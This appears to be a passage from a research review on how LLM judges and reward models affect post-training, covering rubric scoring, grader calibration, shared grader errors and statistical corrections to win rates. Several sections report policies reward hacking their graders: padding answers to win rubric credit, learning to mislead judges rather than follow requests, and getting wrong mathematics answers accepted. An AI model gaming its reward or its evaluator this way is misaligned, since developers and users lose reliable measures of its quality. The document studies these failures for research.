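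Ratings probably helped by breaking ties. Training compared eight answers to each question and used how far each one's reward was above or below the group's average. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and all eight answers meet four of them, true-or-false marks give every answer 0.8, and the question contributes nothing to training. A 0-to-10 scale can separate an answer that barely misses the fifth criterion from one that ignores it. Between 26% and 38% of pairs of answers tied with true-or-false marks, and ratings reduced that share in every setting.

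Ties can't fully explain which judge trains the better policy, though. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge wrote its critique before or after its verdict. Putting the verdict first gave the best policy, or one equally good, in 12 of 16 tests. With the smaller judge it did so in all eight, even though it produced more ties than putting the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's faulty critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. The more useful order was also the more accurate one in five of eight settings. Judging all the criteria in a single call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave the better policy in only six of 16 tests.

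As in Malik and colleagues' work, a judge's flaws did less harm in selection than in training. When a judge chose the best of several answers from an untrained policy, the chosen answer scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 points with 40. The judge could read the rubric that the final grader applied, so these gains are probably larger than a developer would get without that rubric.

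*RRC* gives further evidence that how verdicts are converted into rewards matters. Its researchers trained a classifier and a generative reward model on the same preference data. The generative model was clearly better at ranking answers, but most of its lead disappeared when they used the probability of its verdict as the reward. They then had a generative model compare a policy's answers with one another and rewarded each answer for the number of comparisons it won. The trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 35.8% to 41.3%.

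Finer rewards can also backfire. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once, one of which it already followed more often than the other. When each instruction earned half the reward, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only complete success could teach it both. Partial credit worked well when the two instructions were about equally hard at the start. How fine a score should be therefore depends on what the model can already do.

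### Graders that learn reasons as well as verdicts

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Raychev and colleagues, because the policies trained with its reasoning graders received better ratings. The reference grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers to general requests, and Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. The table shows how closely four of the Qwen3 graders agreed with GPT-OSS-120B, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and whether GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies they trained stayed high.

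| Training grader | Agreement | Did the policy's reference score hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.88 | No |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 0.90 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.85 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, taught the reference grader's reasoning first | 0.86 | Yes |

The only grader in the table that avoided overoptimisation was small and had lower agreement than either of the 14-billion-parameter graders. It had one training stage that the other reasoning grader lacked, in which it imitated the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B wrote before scoring. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning graders also lacked this stage, because their reference grader wrote no reasoning to imitate. Their graders most resemble the third grader in the table, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

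A developer who chose among the four graders by reference score would have picked the last one, which trained a useless policy. When Liu and colleagues read that policy's outputs, they found that it had learned to mislead graders instead of doing what users asked. The reference grader, GPT-OSS-120B, kept giving these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The last grader was trained to reason like the reference grader, and may have learned its blind spots as well as its judgement.

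In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried teaching graders the reasons humans give. They split annotators' written explanations into separate points, such as "exceeds the word limit", and measured how many of these points a grader also gave. Rewarding a grader only for correct verdicts made its reasons worse. On creative writing, the share of human points it gave fell from 24% to 17%. The share of its reasons that praised one text without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

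Another version of the grader earned a reward only when its verdict was right, and the size of the reward depended on how well its reasons matched the annotators'. A policy trained with this version scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by language models, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the verdict-only grader. The two graders had been right about equally often during training, but the version that learned reasons was more accurate on separate tests, for example by 82.0% to 75.7% on JudgeBench. Better reasons may therefore have helped by making its verdicts more accurate on new kinds of text, a benefit that could not be seen from accuracy on the training data.

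### Changing one property at a time

Accuracy matters when the differences are large, but a gap of a few points on a fixed test is a weak reason to prefer one grader for training. Of the other properties that may matter, the best supported is how well a grader separates the policy's drafts from one another. When *RRC* and Zhang and colleagues changed how judges expressed or converted their verdicts, the policies changed too. The direction of a grader's errors probably matters as well, though the evidence is mostly theoretical. Graders that give sound reasons for their verdicts look promising, but so far only language models have graded the policies trained with them.

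Better calibration may also make a grader a better training target. A grader is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a company study of mathematics problems, reports that one grader's calibration error on the policy's own answers was 0.074, about half that of another built on the same model. The study reports only partial support for the claim that the better-calibrated grader trained a better policy.

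Their design is more useful here than their result. They trained the same policy several times, changing only the reward. Accuracy rose by 4.65 points with their grader, by almost as much with the answer key, and by an insignificant 0.65 points with random rewards. The small gain from random rewards shows that training without useful feedback would have achieved little.

A similar experiment on stories could use one reference grader as the answer key and create two altered versions of it, each with a fifth of its verdicts flipped. One version would have verdicts flipped at random, and the other would have only verdicts against the story with more dialogue flipped. Both would be 80% accurate on the fixed test, so any difference between the resulting policies would come from the direction of the errors. To test score resolution, researchers would keep the verdicts the same and compare a win-or-lose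 reward with a count of wins. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of training method, they would train both direct and reasoning graders by imitation and by reinforcement learning, then pick checkpoints with equal accuracy.

Each version would need several training runs, because a better result from a single run could be due to chance rather than a better grader. People would then make about 400 independent comparisons of the final stories for each pair of versions.

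A developer who lacks the resources for all this can still save several checkpoints of a grader and try each in a short training run. The trial should use the policy that the developer plans to train. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the grader that ranked higher of two 4-billion-parameter graders with the smallest policy ranked lower with the three larger ones.

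## Whether gains survive a change of grader

Developers often check a trained policy's gain with a second grader that was not used in training. This check has exposed some large false gains, but it has also passed texts that people thought were worse.

### Gains that stronger graders rejected

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, and a prompted judge decided which criteria an answer met. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, with otherwise identical settings. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

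Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both. All of these graders were prompted judges, so the study's findings apply to fine-tuned reward models only by analogy.

To measure how much of the policy's progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. Then

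exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the training grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. If all three panel members reject four of them and only two members reject another two, the rate is 40%, because only unanimous rejections count. The measure therefore tends to understate the problem.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
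|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that no panel member accepted. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

A rising rate doesn't by itself show that the answers got worse, because the rate is a share and can also rise when real improvements run out. If a grader wrongly credits 20 new criteria at every check while the number it correctly credits falls from 30 to 10, the rate rises from 40% to 67%, although the policy is gaining false credit no faster than before.

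HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, gives better evidence that the gains survived a change of grader. The policy trained with the weak grader reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end of training. Each result comes from a single training run.

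Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger grader may therefore make the same kinds of mistake, only less often, which limits its value as an independent check.

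One warning sign in the study can be measured without a second grader. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end or close to it. Because this measure takes the rubric as its standard, it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

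### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

The medical rubrics were flawed. When the panel of three models used them to compare answers, it preferred the policy trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% of prompts.

The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for accuracy or the absence of faults. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, and after training, its answers were much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and they did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix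 the problem.

No people compared the answers, so the judgement against the trained policy also comes from model graders. The researchers had checked the panel against human experts only on single criteria, where it predicted an expert's judgement about as well as another expert did. Still, prompted judges more often err by favouring long answers, so the usual length bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the shorter ones.

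### How a second grader can share the error

A second grader can detect only errors that it doesn't make. Suppose a grader's score is the sum of a text's quality, an error shared by all graders of its kind and an error of its own. Let the three parts be independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Selecting texts by this score then raises each part in proportion to its variance, by the rule Gao and colleagues gave for a single error.

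If selection raises the training grader's score by 1 point, quality rises by 0.5, the shared error by 0.25 and the grader's own error by 0.25. The score from a second grader with the same shared error will rise by 0.75. The developer will therefore conclude that three quarters of the original gain is real, although only half of it reflects better quality.

Selecting with the average of four graders cuts the variance of their separate errors to 0.125, so 62% of any gain in the average score is real. Adding more such graders can't raise that share above 67%, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share. To exceed this limit, the developer needs a grader with different errors.

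### Translations chosen by a learned metric

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem earlier. They use learned metrics, which are language models fine-tuned on human ratings of translations and are therefore similar to classifier reward models. A translation system can generate many candidates and use a metric to select one, much like best-of-n selection. Developers knew that the selected translations would score well on that metric, so some checked the result with a different one.

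Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested that practice in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They used Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate 128 candidate translations of each passage. They used some metrics to score each candidate directly. They used others for minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares each candidate with all the candidates and selects the one with the highest average score. They produced the baseline translation by always taking the most probable next token. The table shows the result of selecting translations with MetricX, a learned metric.

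| Scored by | Default translation | Chosen by MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET-XXL, a learned metric | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL, a learned metric | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| chrF, character overlap with a reference | 57.2 | 50.3 |

The gain also appeared on the two other learned metrics, but not in human ratings. Raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen by a single metric were generally no better than the default, and in some language pairs they were significantly worse. Raters scored translations chosen by a reference-free version of MetricX below the default ones, although six other learned metrics scored them higher. Character overlap did fall, but it is a weak guide because it usually matched human ratings less closely than the learned metrics did.

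A second grader can share the first one's errors. In one Chinese passage, a seller says that an item has not been sent yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both chose a fluent mistranslation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. Two other learned metrics scored that translation lower. A developer who checked MetricX's choice with XCOMET-XXL would have missed the mistake, but checking with either of the other two might have caught it.

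Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. The best combination included both learned metrics and overlap metrics. Raters found its translations significantly better than the default overall, and it came first in five of the six language pairs.

Earlier studies found that people did prefer translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that default translations have since become so fluent that choosing by a metric improves them less, and that the metric's errors now outweigh its benefits. Raters scored the default translations above the professional references. The same could happen with stories as policies improve. However, the study had only one rater per translation, and most passages were short.

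A follow-up by Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found similar distortions with a 7-billion-parameter translation model that generated 20 candidates per passage. It also tested Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, two fine-tuned graders that produce written verdicts. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2 raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 and InstructScore's slightly, but lowered the score from COMET, a learned translation metric, from 81.6 to 80.8. Selecting with InstructScore also raised the Prometheus 2 score and lowered the COMET score. Selecting with one fine-tuned grader can therefore raise the scores from a second while lowering those from a third.

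Pombal and colleagues also used metrics less directly, to pick 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. Models trained on the selected examples beat a model trained on random ones on most metrics, including measures of overlap. Each metric still tended to favour the model trained on its own selection, so the results support filtering but don't show which filter was best. The researchers propose a statistical correction for such biases.

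### Wrong answers that several models accept

Prompted judges from different companies can share errors as well. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, using the same model as policy and judge. The judge did not see the correct answers. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the policy's answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Zhou then had other models judge the policy's wrong answers.

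| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The training judge's rate rose by 25.5 points. The rise was almost as large when Qwen3-8B was the judge, but only about a third as large with Llama. A judge from another family was therefore a better check, though not a reliable one, since Gemma's rate still rose by 15 points.

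The panel of three failed mostly because each member accepted so many wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training (0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568). Shared errors raised the actual rate by another 8 percentage points. Training the policy to satisfy the whole panel did not solve the problem either.

Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. A judge can't do this for a story, which has no correct answer, but a grader of research reports could look up the key figures before reading what the report says about them.

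Zhou limited the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the policy could reason and was right 84% of the time before training, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy was only about 9 points. The size of the effect in the table is therefore not typical of a capable policy.

A stronger training judge may leave errors that are harder for a second judge to catch. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), errors that policies learned against the two stronger training judges partly fooled a Llama judge, while errors learned against the weakest judge hardly did. Within one model family, policies exploited weaker judges faster. These results suggest that a weaker grader fails sooner, but in ways that other graders can detect more easily. The evidence is thin, and none of it comes from long writing.

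Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning graders, which used fine-tuned graders for training, gives a more extreme case. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with one of these graders, which had 4 billion parameters, was useless, but the reference grader, GPT-OSS-120B, rated it highly. The researchers then tested the Llama model on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. Arena-Hard uses different prompts and instructions from those in training.

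The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and well above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). Another policy, trained with a fine-tuned pairwise grader, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, compared with 92.4% and 86.8% for OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025. This second policy's outputs also misled GPT-4.1, so its scores were not evidence of better writing.

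GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so they may share more weaknesses than two models from different companies would. Policies trained from two other base models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so misleading one grader does not guarantee success with another. The reference grader's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which hinted at the problem.

A second grader can still be useful even if it comes from the same model family as the first. In Raychev and colleagues' story experiments, for example, another Qwen3 model chose the supposedly better stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

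### Writing gains that experts confirmed

Some gains have survived a change of grader. The best example for long texts is *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each request, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a rubric and five candidate texts, and the text that scored highest on the rubric became a training example. The policies first learned to imitate these examples, then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B's rubric scores as the reward. They saw the rubric along with the request, and a small model supplied the rubric for new requests.

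Four other language models and four human experts then scored the texts. All four models and the experts scored the 8-billion-parameter policy highest. The experts also ranked both policies above LongWriter-Zero, which is four times as large as the larger policy. The next table compares the experts' scores with those of the WritingBench critic, the fine-tuned grader that gave high marks to gibberish in Jia and colleagues' experiment.

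| Policy | WritingBench critic | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.681 to 0.863 | 0.546 to 0.708 |
| 8B | 0.713 to 0.871 | 0.592 to 0.741 |

The experts gave lower scores throughout, but their scores rose about 90% as much as the critic's, so most of the gain evidently did not come from the critic's flaws. On HelloBench, a separate test of long writing graded by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 0.682 to 0.733, and its texts were about 18% longer.

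The experts used the same criteria, scale and scoring formula as the model graders. The criteria came from WritingBench, not from the rubrics used in training, so the gain was not tied to those rubrics. The experts' scores are good evidence that the texts met the criteria, but they don't show that readers using their own standards would have preferred these texts. One of the four outside models, Qwen3-235B, is also from the same model family as the grader used in training.

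Much of the gain probably came before the policy was trained directly against a grader. The smaller policy's WritingBench score rose from 0.681 to 0.816 through imitating the selected examples with rubrics in its prompts. Reinforcement learning then added 0.047, about a quarter of the total gain. The reported expert scores don't separate these stages, so they can't show whether the gain from reinforcement learning alone survived a change of grader.

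### A deep-research agent with new instructions

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and optimised the instructions for an AI agent that writes reports with citations. GPT-5.4 ran the agent, and GPT-5.5 read its results and rewrote the instructions. A wrong answer scored zero. Otherwise the score depended mainly on whether the cited pages existed in the collection, were relevant and supported the claims. Two smaller OpenAI models judged relevance and support.

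Most of the apparent gain disappeared on new topics, even with the same grader. The best version of the instructions raised scores by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select it, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the winner's curse, since the sample was small and the scores were noisy. Two repeat runs gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the new topics.

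They then rescored 12 of the new tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company. The gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 for the original judges on the same tasks. Twelve tasks are far too few to tell whether the original judges understated the improvement. If results vary as much as they did across the 500 tasks, the margin of error is about ±0.2, so the outside judge's result is compatible with no gain.

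On 200 new tasks, the average share of citations that pointed to a page in the collection rose from 83% to 91%. This is stronger evidence because software can check it without a judge, so a bias shared by language models can't explain the rise. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. Claude agreed with the researcher on relevance 91% of the time, compared with 78% for the original judge. On factual support, both agreed with the researcher 80% of the time.

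The kind of feedback also mattered. The new instructions gained 0.075 on 120 tasks about new topics when GPT-5.5 received separate results for each part of the score, but lost 0.021 when it received only the overall score. Each figure averages just two runs, but the difference makes sense because an overall score doesn't show the optimiser which fault to fix.

### Three training judges for the same policy

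Another way to look for grader-specific gains is to repeat the training with a different judge. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *QUBRIC* with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. They first rewrote vague requests as specific scenarios, then wrote rubrics that contained the facts a judge would need. A criterion might require the answer to explain why water expands when it freezes and include the correct explanation, so the judge doesn't have to supply the physics itself.

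Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the resulting policies, including one for which it had also been the training judge.

| Training judge | Hard requests | Creative writing | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Every version improved on the starting policy. The policy trained with Sonnet did no better than the others when Sonnet graded it, which suggests that not much of the gain was specific to the training judge. However, Sonnet rewarded longer responses during training, and more of that policy's outputs hit the length limit, which may have hidden an advantage.

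The training and evaluation judges in the main experiments also erred in opposite directions. When people checked 100 verdicts, they found that the training judge, Qwen3-235B, had wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed one. The main evaluation judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. A policy that had only exploited Qwen's leniency should therefore have gained little with Sonnet 4. The checkers could see the judges' labels, so they may have agreed with them too readily.

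The policy also improved from 64.5% to 68.8% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. MuSR has fixed correct answers, so no judge can inflate the score, but the result comes from a single run.

A change of grader can alter the size of a gain without changing its direction. On the legal questions, training with Qwen3-235B added 8.9 points when Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers, but only 4.2 when Sonnet 4.6 did. A developer who reported only one of these figures would make the gain seem more precisely known than it is.

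Zhang and colleagues also trained the same starting policy with a fine-tuned classifier from the Skywork series. The policy's score fell from 71.0 to 25.8 on hard Arena-Hard requests and from 51.6 to 21.4 on creative writing. Its responses grew long enough to exceed the benchmark's limits, which probably explains much of the drop. With a penalty for length, the policy scored 71.4 on hard requests but only 42.3 on creative writing. A developer who used only two instruction-following tests would have missed the problem, because the policy trained without the penalty improved on them, from 40.2 to 45.7 and from 82.2 to 84.1.

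### What separates the two groups

The studies differ partly in what they asked the second grader to do. A higher training score has four possible explanations. Each would produce a different pattern of results if both other graders and human readers compared the texts, with and without the training criteria.

| Explanation | Other graders, same criteria | Other graders, no criteria | Readers, same criteria | Readers, no criteria |
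|---|---|---|---|---|
| The texts are better | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| The policy exploits errors of one grader | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| The policy exploits errors that graders share | Gain | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| The criteria leave out important faults | Gain | No gain | Gain | No gain |

The table helps compare the studies, though real cases will mix these patterns. With the weak grader, most of the false gain in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run came from errors that the stronger graders did not share. With the strong grader, the remaining problem lay mainly in the criteria. The translation results and Liu and colleagues' policies fit the pattern of shared errors, since other graders' scores showed gains that people could not see.

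Writer-R1 did well when models and experts judged it by WritingBench's criteria instead of its training rubrics, which is a harder test. However, language models wrote both sets of criteria, so both may leave out the same faults, and the experts did not judge the texts without criteria. The results could therefore reflect either better writing or gaps that the two sets share. The medical policy trained with the strong grader shows that the second explanation is possible. It also improved on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in its training, but lost when judges compared its answers without a rubric.

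QUBRIC was tested more broadly, including on one test with fixed answers, so its gains are less likely to result from incomplete criteria. However, no human readers compared its policies' responses.

The quality of the training grader matters, since it was the only planned difference between runs in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. The amount of optimisation probably matters too. Lumer and colleagues compared only seven versions of the instructions, QUBRIC's main policy trained for 60 steps, and Writer-R1 started from the best of five drafts. In contrast, Kovacs and colleagues chose the best of 128, and Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps without a KL penalty. But Zhou's policy went wrong after only two rounds of training, so light optimisation does not guarantee that gains will survive a change of grader.

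Specific criteria may also help. In QUBRIC, different judges agreed more on criteria that contained the necessary facts (an average kappa of 0.72) than on those that left the judge to supply them (0.61), though the second group had only 59 verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics also mostly required specific content, but a weak grader still misapplied them.

The researchers' aims may explain some of the contrast. Those who reported lasting gains were mostly presenting a new training method, while most of those who reported false gains had set out to study how graders fail. The two groups chose different policies, tasks and checks, so counting successes and failures would be a poor way to estimate how often gains survive in practice.

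### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one story-writing policy, each against a different grader, and applying all four checks to each result. The graders should include a weak and a strong prompted judge that use the same rubric, and a reward model fine-tuned on readers' choices. Researchers would save each policy early in training, when a reference grader scores it highest, and at the end.

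A fine-tuned reward model has no written criteria, but its training labels serve a similar purpose. For a grader trained on Reddit votes, the closest equivalent to using the same criteria would be to compare the stories using other graders trained on those votes and readers from the same forum. The remaining two checks would use graders trained on other labels and readers from outside the forum to pick the better story.

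Each check would need about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference for the trained policy's stories. Several training runs per grader would show whether a difference came from the grader or from chance. If early versions of the policy passed all four checks and later ones failed, the amount of optimisation would be the main cause of the failures. If even early versions pleased only readers from the forum, more careful optimisation would not help, and the developer would need different labels.

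## How to test a claimed gain

Suppose a paper claims that training has improved a policy's stories because a grader scores them above the old ones 65% of the time. Researchers on both sides of the last dispute accept that the grader makes mistakes. Some argue that they can measure its error on a small human-labelled sample and correct the win rate. Others think only fresh human judgements of the new stories can settle the claim. The choice affects the budget, because a person takes about 25 minutes to read a pair of 3,000-word stories.

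### Correcting a win rate with error rates

Doctors have the same problem with screening tests, which miss some patients and flag some healthy people. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. Let a be how often the grader picks the new text when readers prefer the new one, and b how often it picks the old text when readers prefer the old one. If readers prefer the new text in a share w of all pairs, the grader will pick it in a share

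g = wa + (1 − w)(1 − b)

The second term covers the pairs on which the grader wrongly picks the new text. Solving for w gives the corrected win rate:

w = (g + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

As an invented example, let a be 85% and b be 75%. If readers like the old and new stories equally, w is 50%. The grader then picks the new story correctly in 42.5% of pairs and incorrectly in 12.5%, so the measured win rate is 55%. Applying the formula to 55% gives 0.30 / 0.60, which is the true 50%.

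Now suppose that a team trains the policy against this grader, and the policy learns to end every story with a neat moral, which raises the grader's scores but doesn't appeal to readers. When readers prefer the old story, the grader now agrees with them only 55% of the time instead of 75%. The new policy's win rate under the grader is 65%, although readers are still evenly split between the old and new stories.

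| Estimate | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.425 + 0.225 | 65% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | (0.65 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) | 67% |
| Corrected with the new error rates | (0.65 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.55 − 1) | 50% |

Correcting with the old error rates gives a worse estimate than not correcting at all. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general rule that the error remaining after such a correction equals the distortion from the changed rates divided by the old value of a + b − 1. Here the fall from 75% to 55% adds 10 points to the reported win rate. Dividing by 0.60 gives an error of 16.7 points, which is the gap between 50% and 67%.

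Some teams regularly regrade a fixed set of labelled texts to check that a grader still works. Li points out that this can reveal a change in the grader, such as a new model version, but not errors that appear only on new texts.

### How much error rates change in practice

Li measured the problem on coding agents, where software tests show whether a fix works. Three language models judged fixes by 35 agents for 250 software issues without seeing the test results, and Li compared 20 pairs of related versions. The judges' raw verdicts misstated the difference between two versions by 3.8 points. Correcting the verdicts with the judges' error rates on the older version raised the error to 19.5 points. Part of the increase is sampling noise, which the formula also magnifies. But the judges' error rates did change. They accepted failed fixes more often when the agent was more capable, perhaps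 because a capable agent's failures look more convincing.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a larger change than the one in the invented example. The share of wrong answers that one automatic checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote the answers became stronger.

Reusing error rates can also reverse a ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Gemma trailed by about 12 points in the two judges' raw verdicts. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other, and the margins of error excluded a tie. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, so one set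 of rates could not fit both.

None of these studies used stories or reports, but the arithmetic is the same for any kind of text. A policy trained against a grader also has more opportunity to find the grader's errors than an agent that never received the grader's scores.

A developer can test whether old error rates still apply by having people label a small sample from each new policy. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) built a similar audit for chat answers, but used GPT-5 instead of people as the better source of scores. They used one policy's answers to learn how to convert a cheap judge's scores into GPT-5's, then checked the conversion on four other policies. It held for three and failed for the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful. When the audit fails, they advise relearning the conversion or making no claim about absolute quality. However, a deliberately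 unhelpful policy is easier to catch than one that has learned to look good.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to label new texts anyway, there is a better way to use their labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of real measurements with a much larger set of model predictions. For a win rate, readers judge a random sample of the pairs under test, while the grader judges those pairs and thousands more. The estimate is

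readers' win rate in the sample + λ × (grader's win rate on all pairs − grader's win rate in the sample)

Suppose readers choose the new story in 51% of 200 sampled pairs. The grader chooses it in 66% of those pairs but 65% of all pairs, which suggests that the sample slightly favours the new stories. With λ = 1, the estimate is 51 + (65 − 66), or 50%. A general bias towards new stories raises both of the grader's figures, so it cancels out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased.

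The choice of λ affects the precision. At λ = 0 the grader has no influence. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, chooses λ automatically. The next table gives 95% margins of error for the trained policy in the invented example, assuming that readers label 200 pairs and that the grader has judged so many pairs that its overall win rate is practically exact.

| Use of the 200 labels | Margin of error |
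|---|---|
| Count the readers' choices and ignore the grader | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±7.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.44) | ±6.3 points |
| Error-rate formula with newly measured rates | ±15 points |

The error-rate formula does badly because it has to estimate two rates from the labels and then divides by a small number. It was attractive because old labels could be reused, but training against the grader removes that advantage. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that, at a win rate near 50%, the formula beats counting readers' choices only if the grader agrees with readers at least 85% of the time in both directions. The LitBench classifier matched 78% of Reddit votes. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena) was accurate enough, although newer models came closer.

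Even with the best λ, the 200 labels combined with the grader are worth only about 243 labels without it, which saves roughly 18 hours of reading. Before training, when the grader was more accurate, they would have been worth about 314. Optimising against a grader therefore also makes it less useful for checking the result. Li found a similarly small benefit for coding agents, where adding the judge to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the margin of error by only 5%. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier theoretical result that such corrections can at best halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates.

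Small samples can still give misleading estimates. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8, and most of its margins of error did not include the true value.

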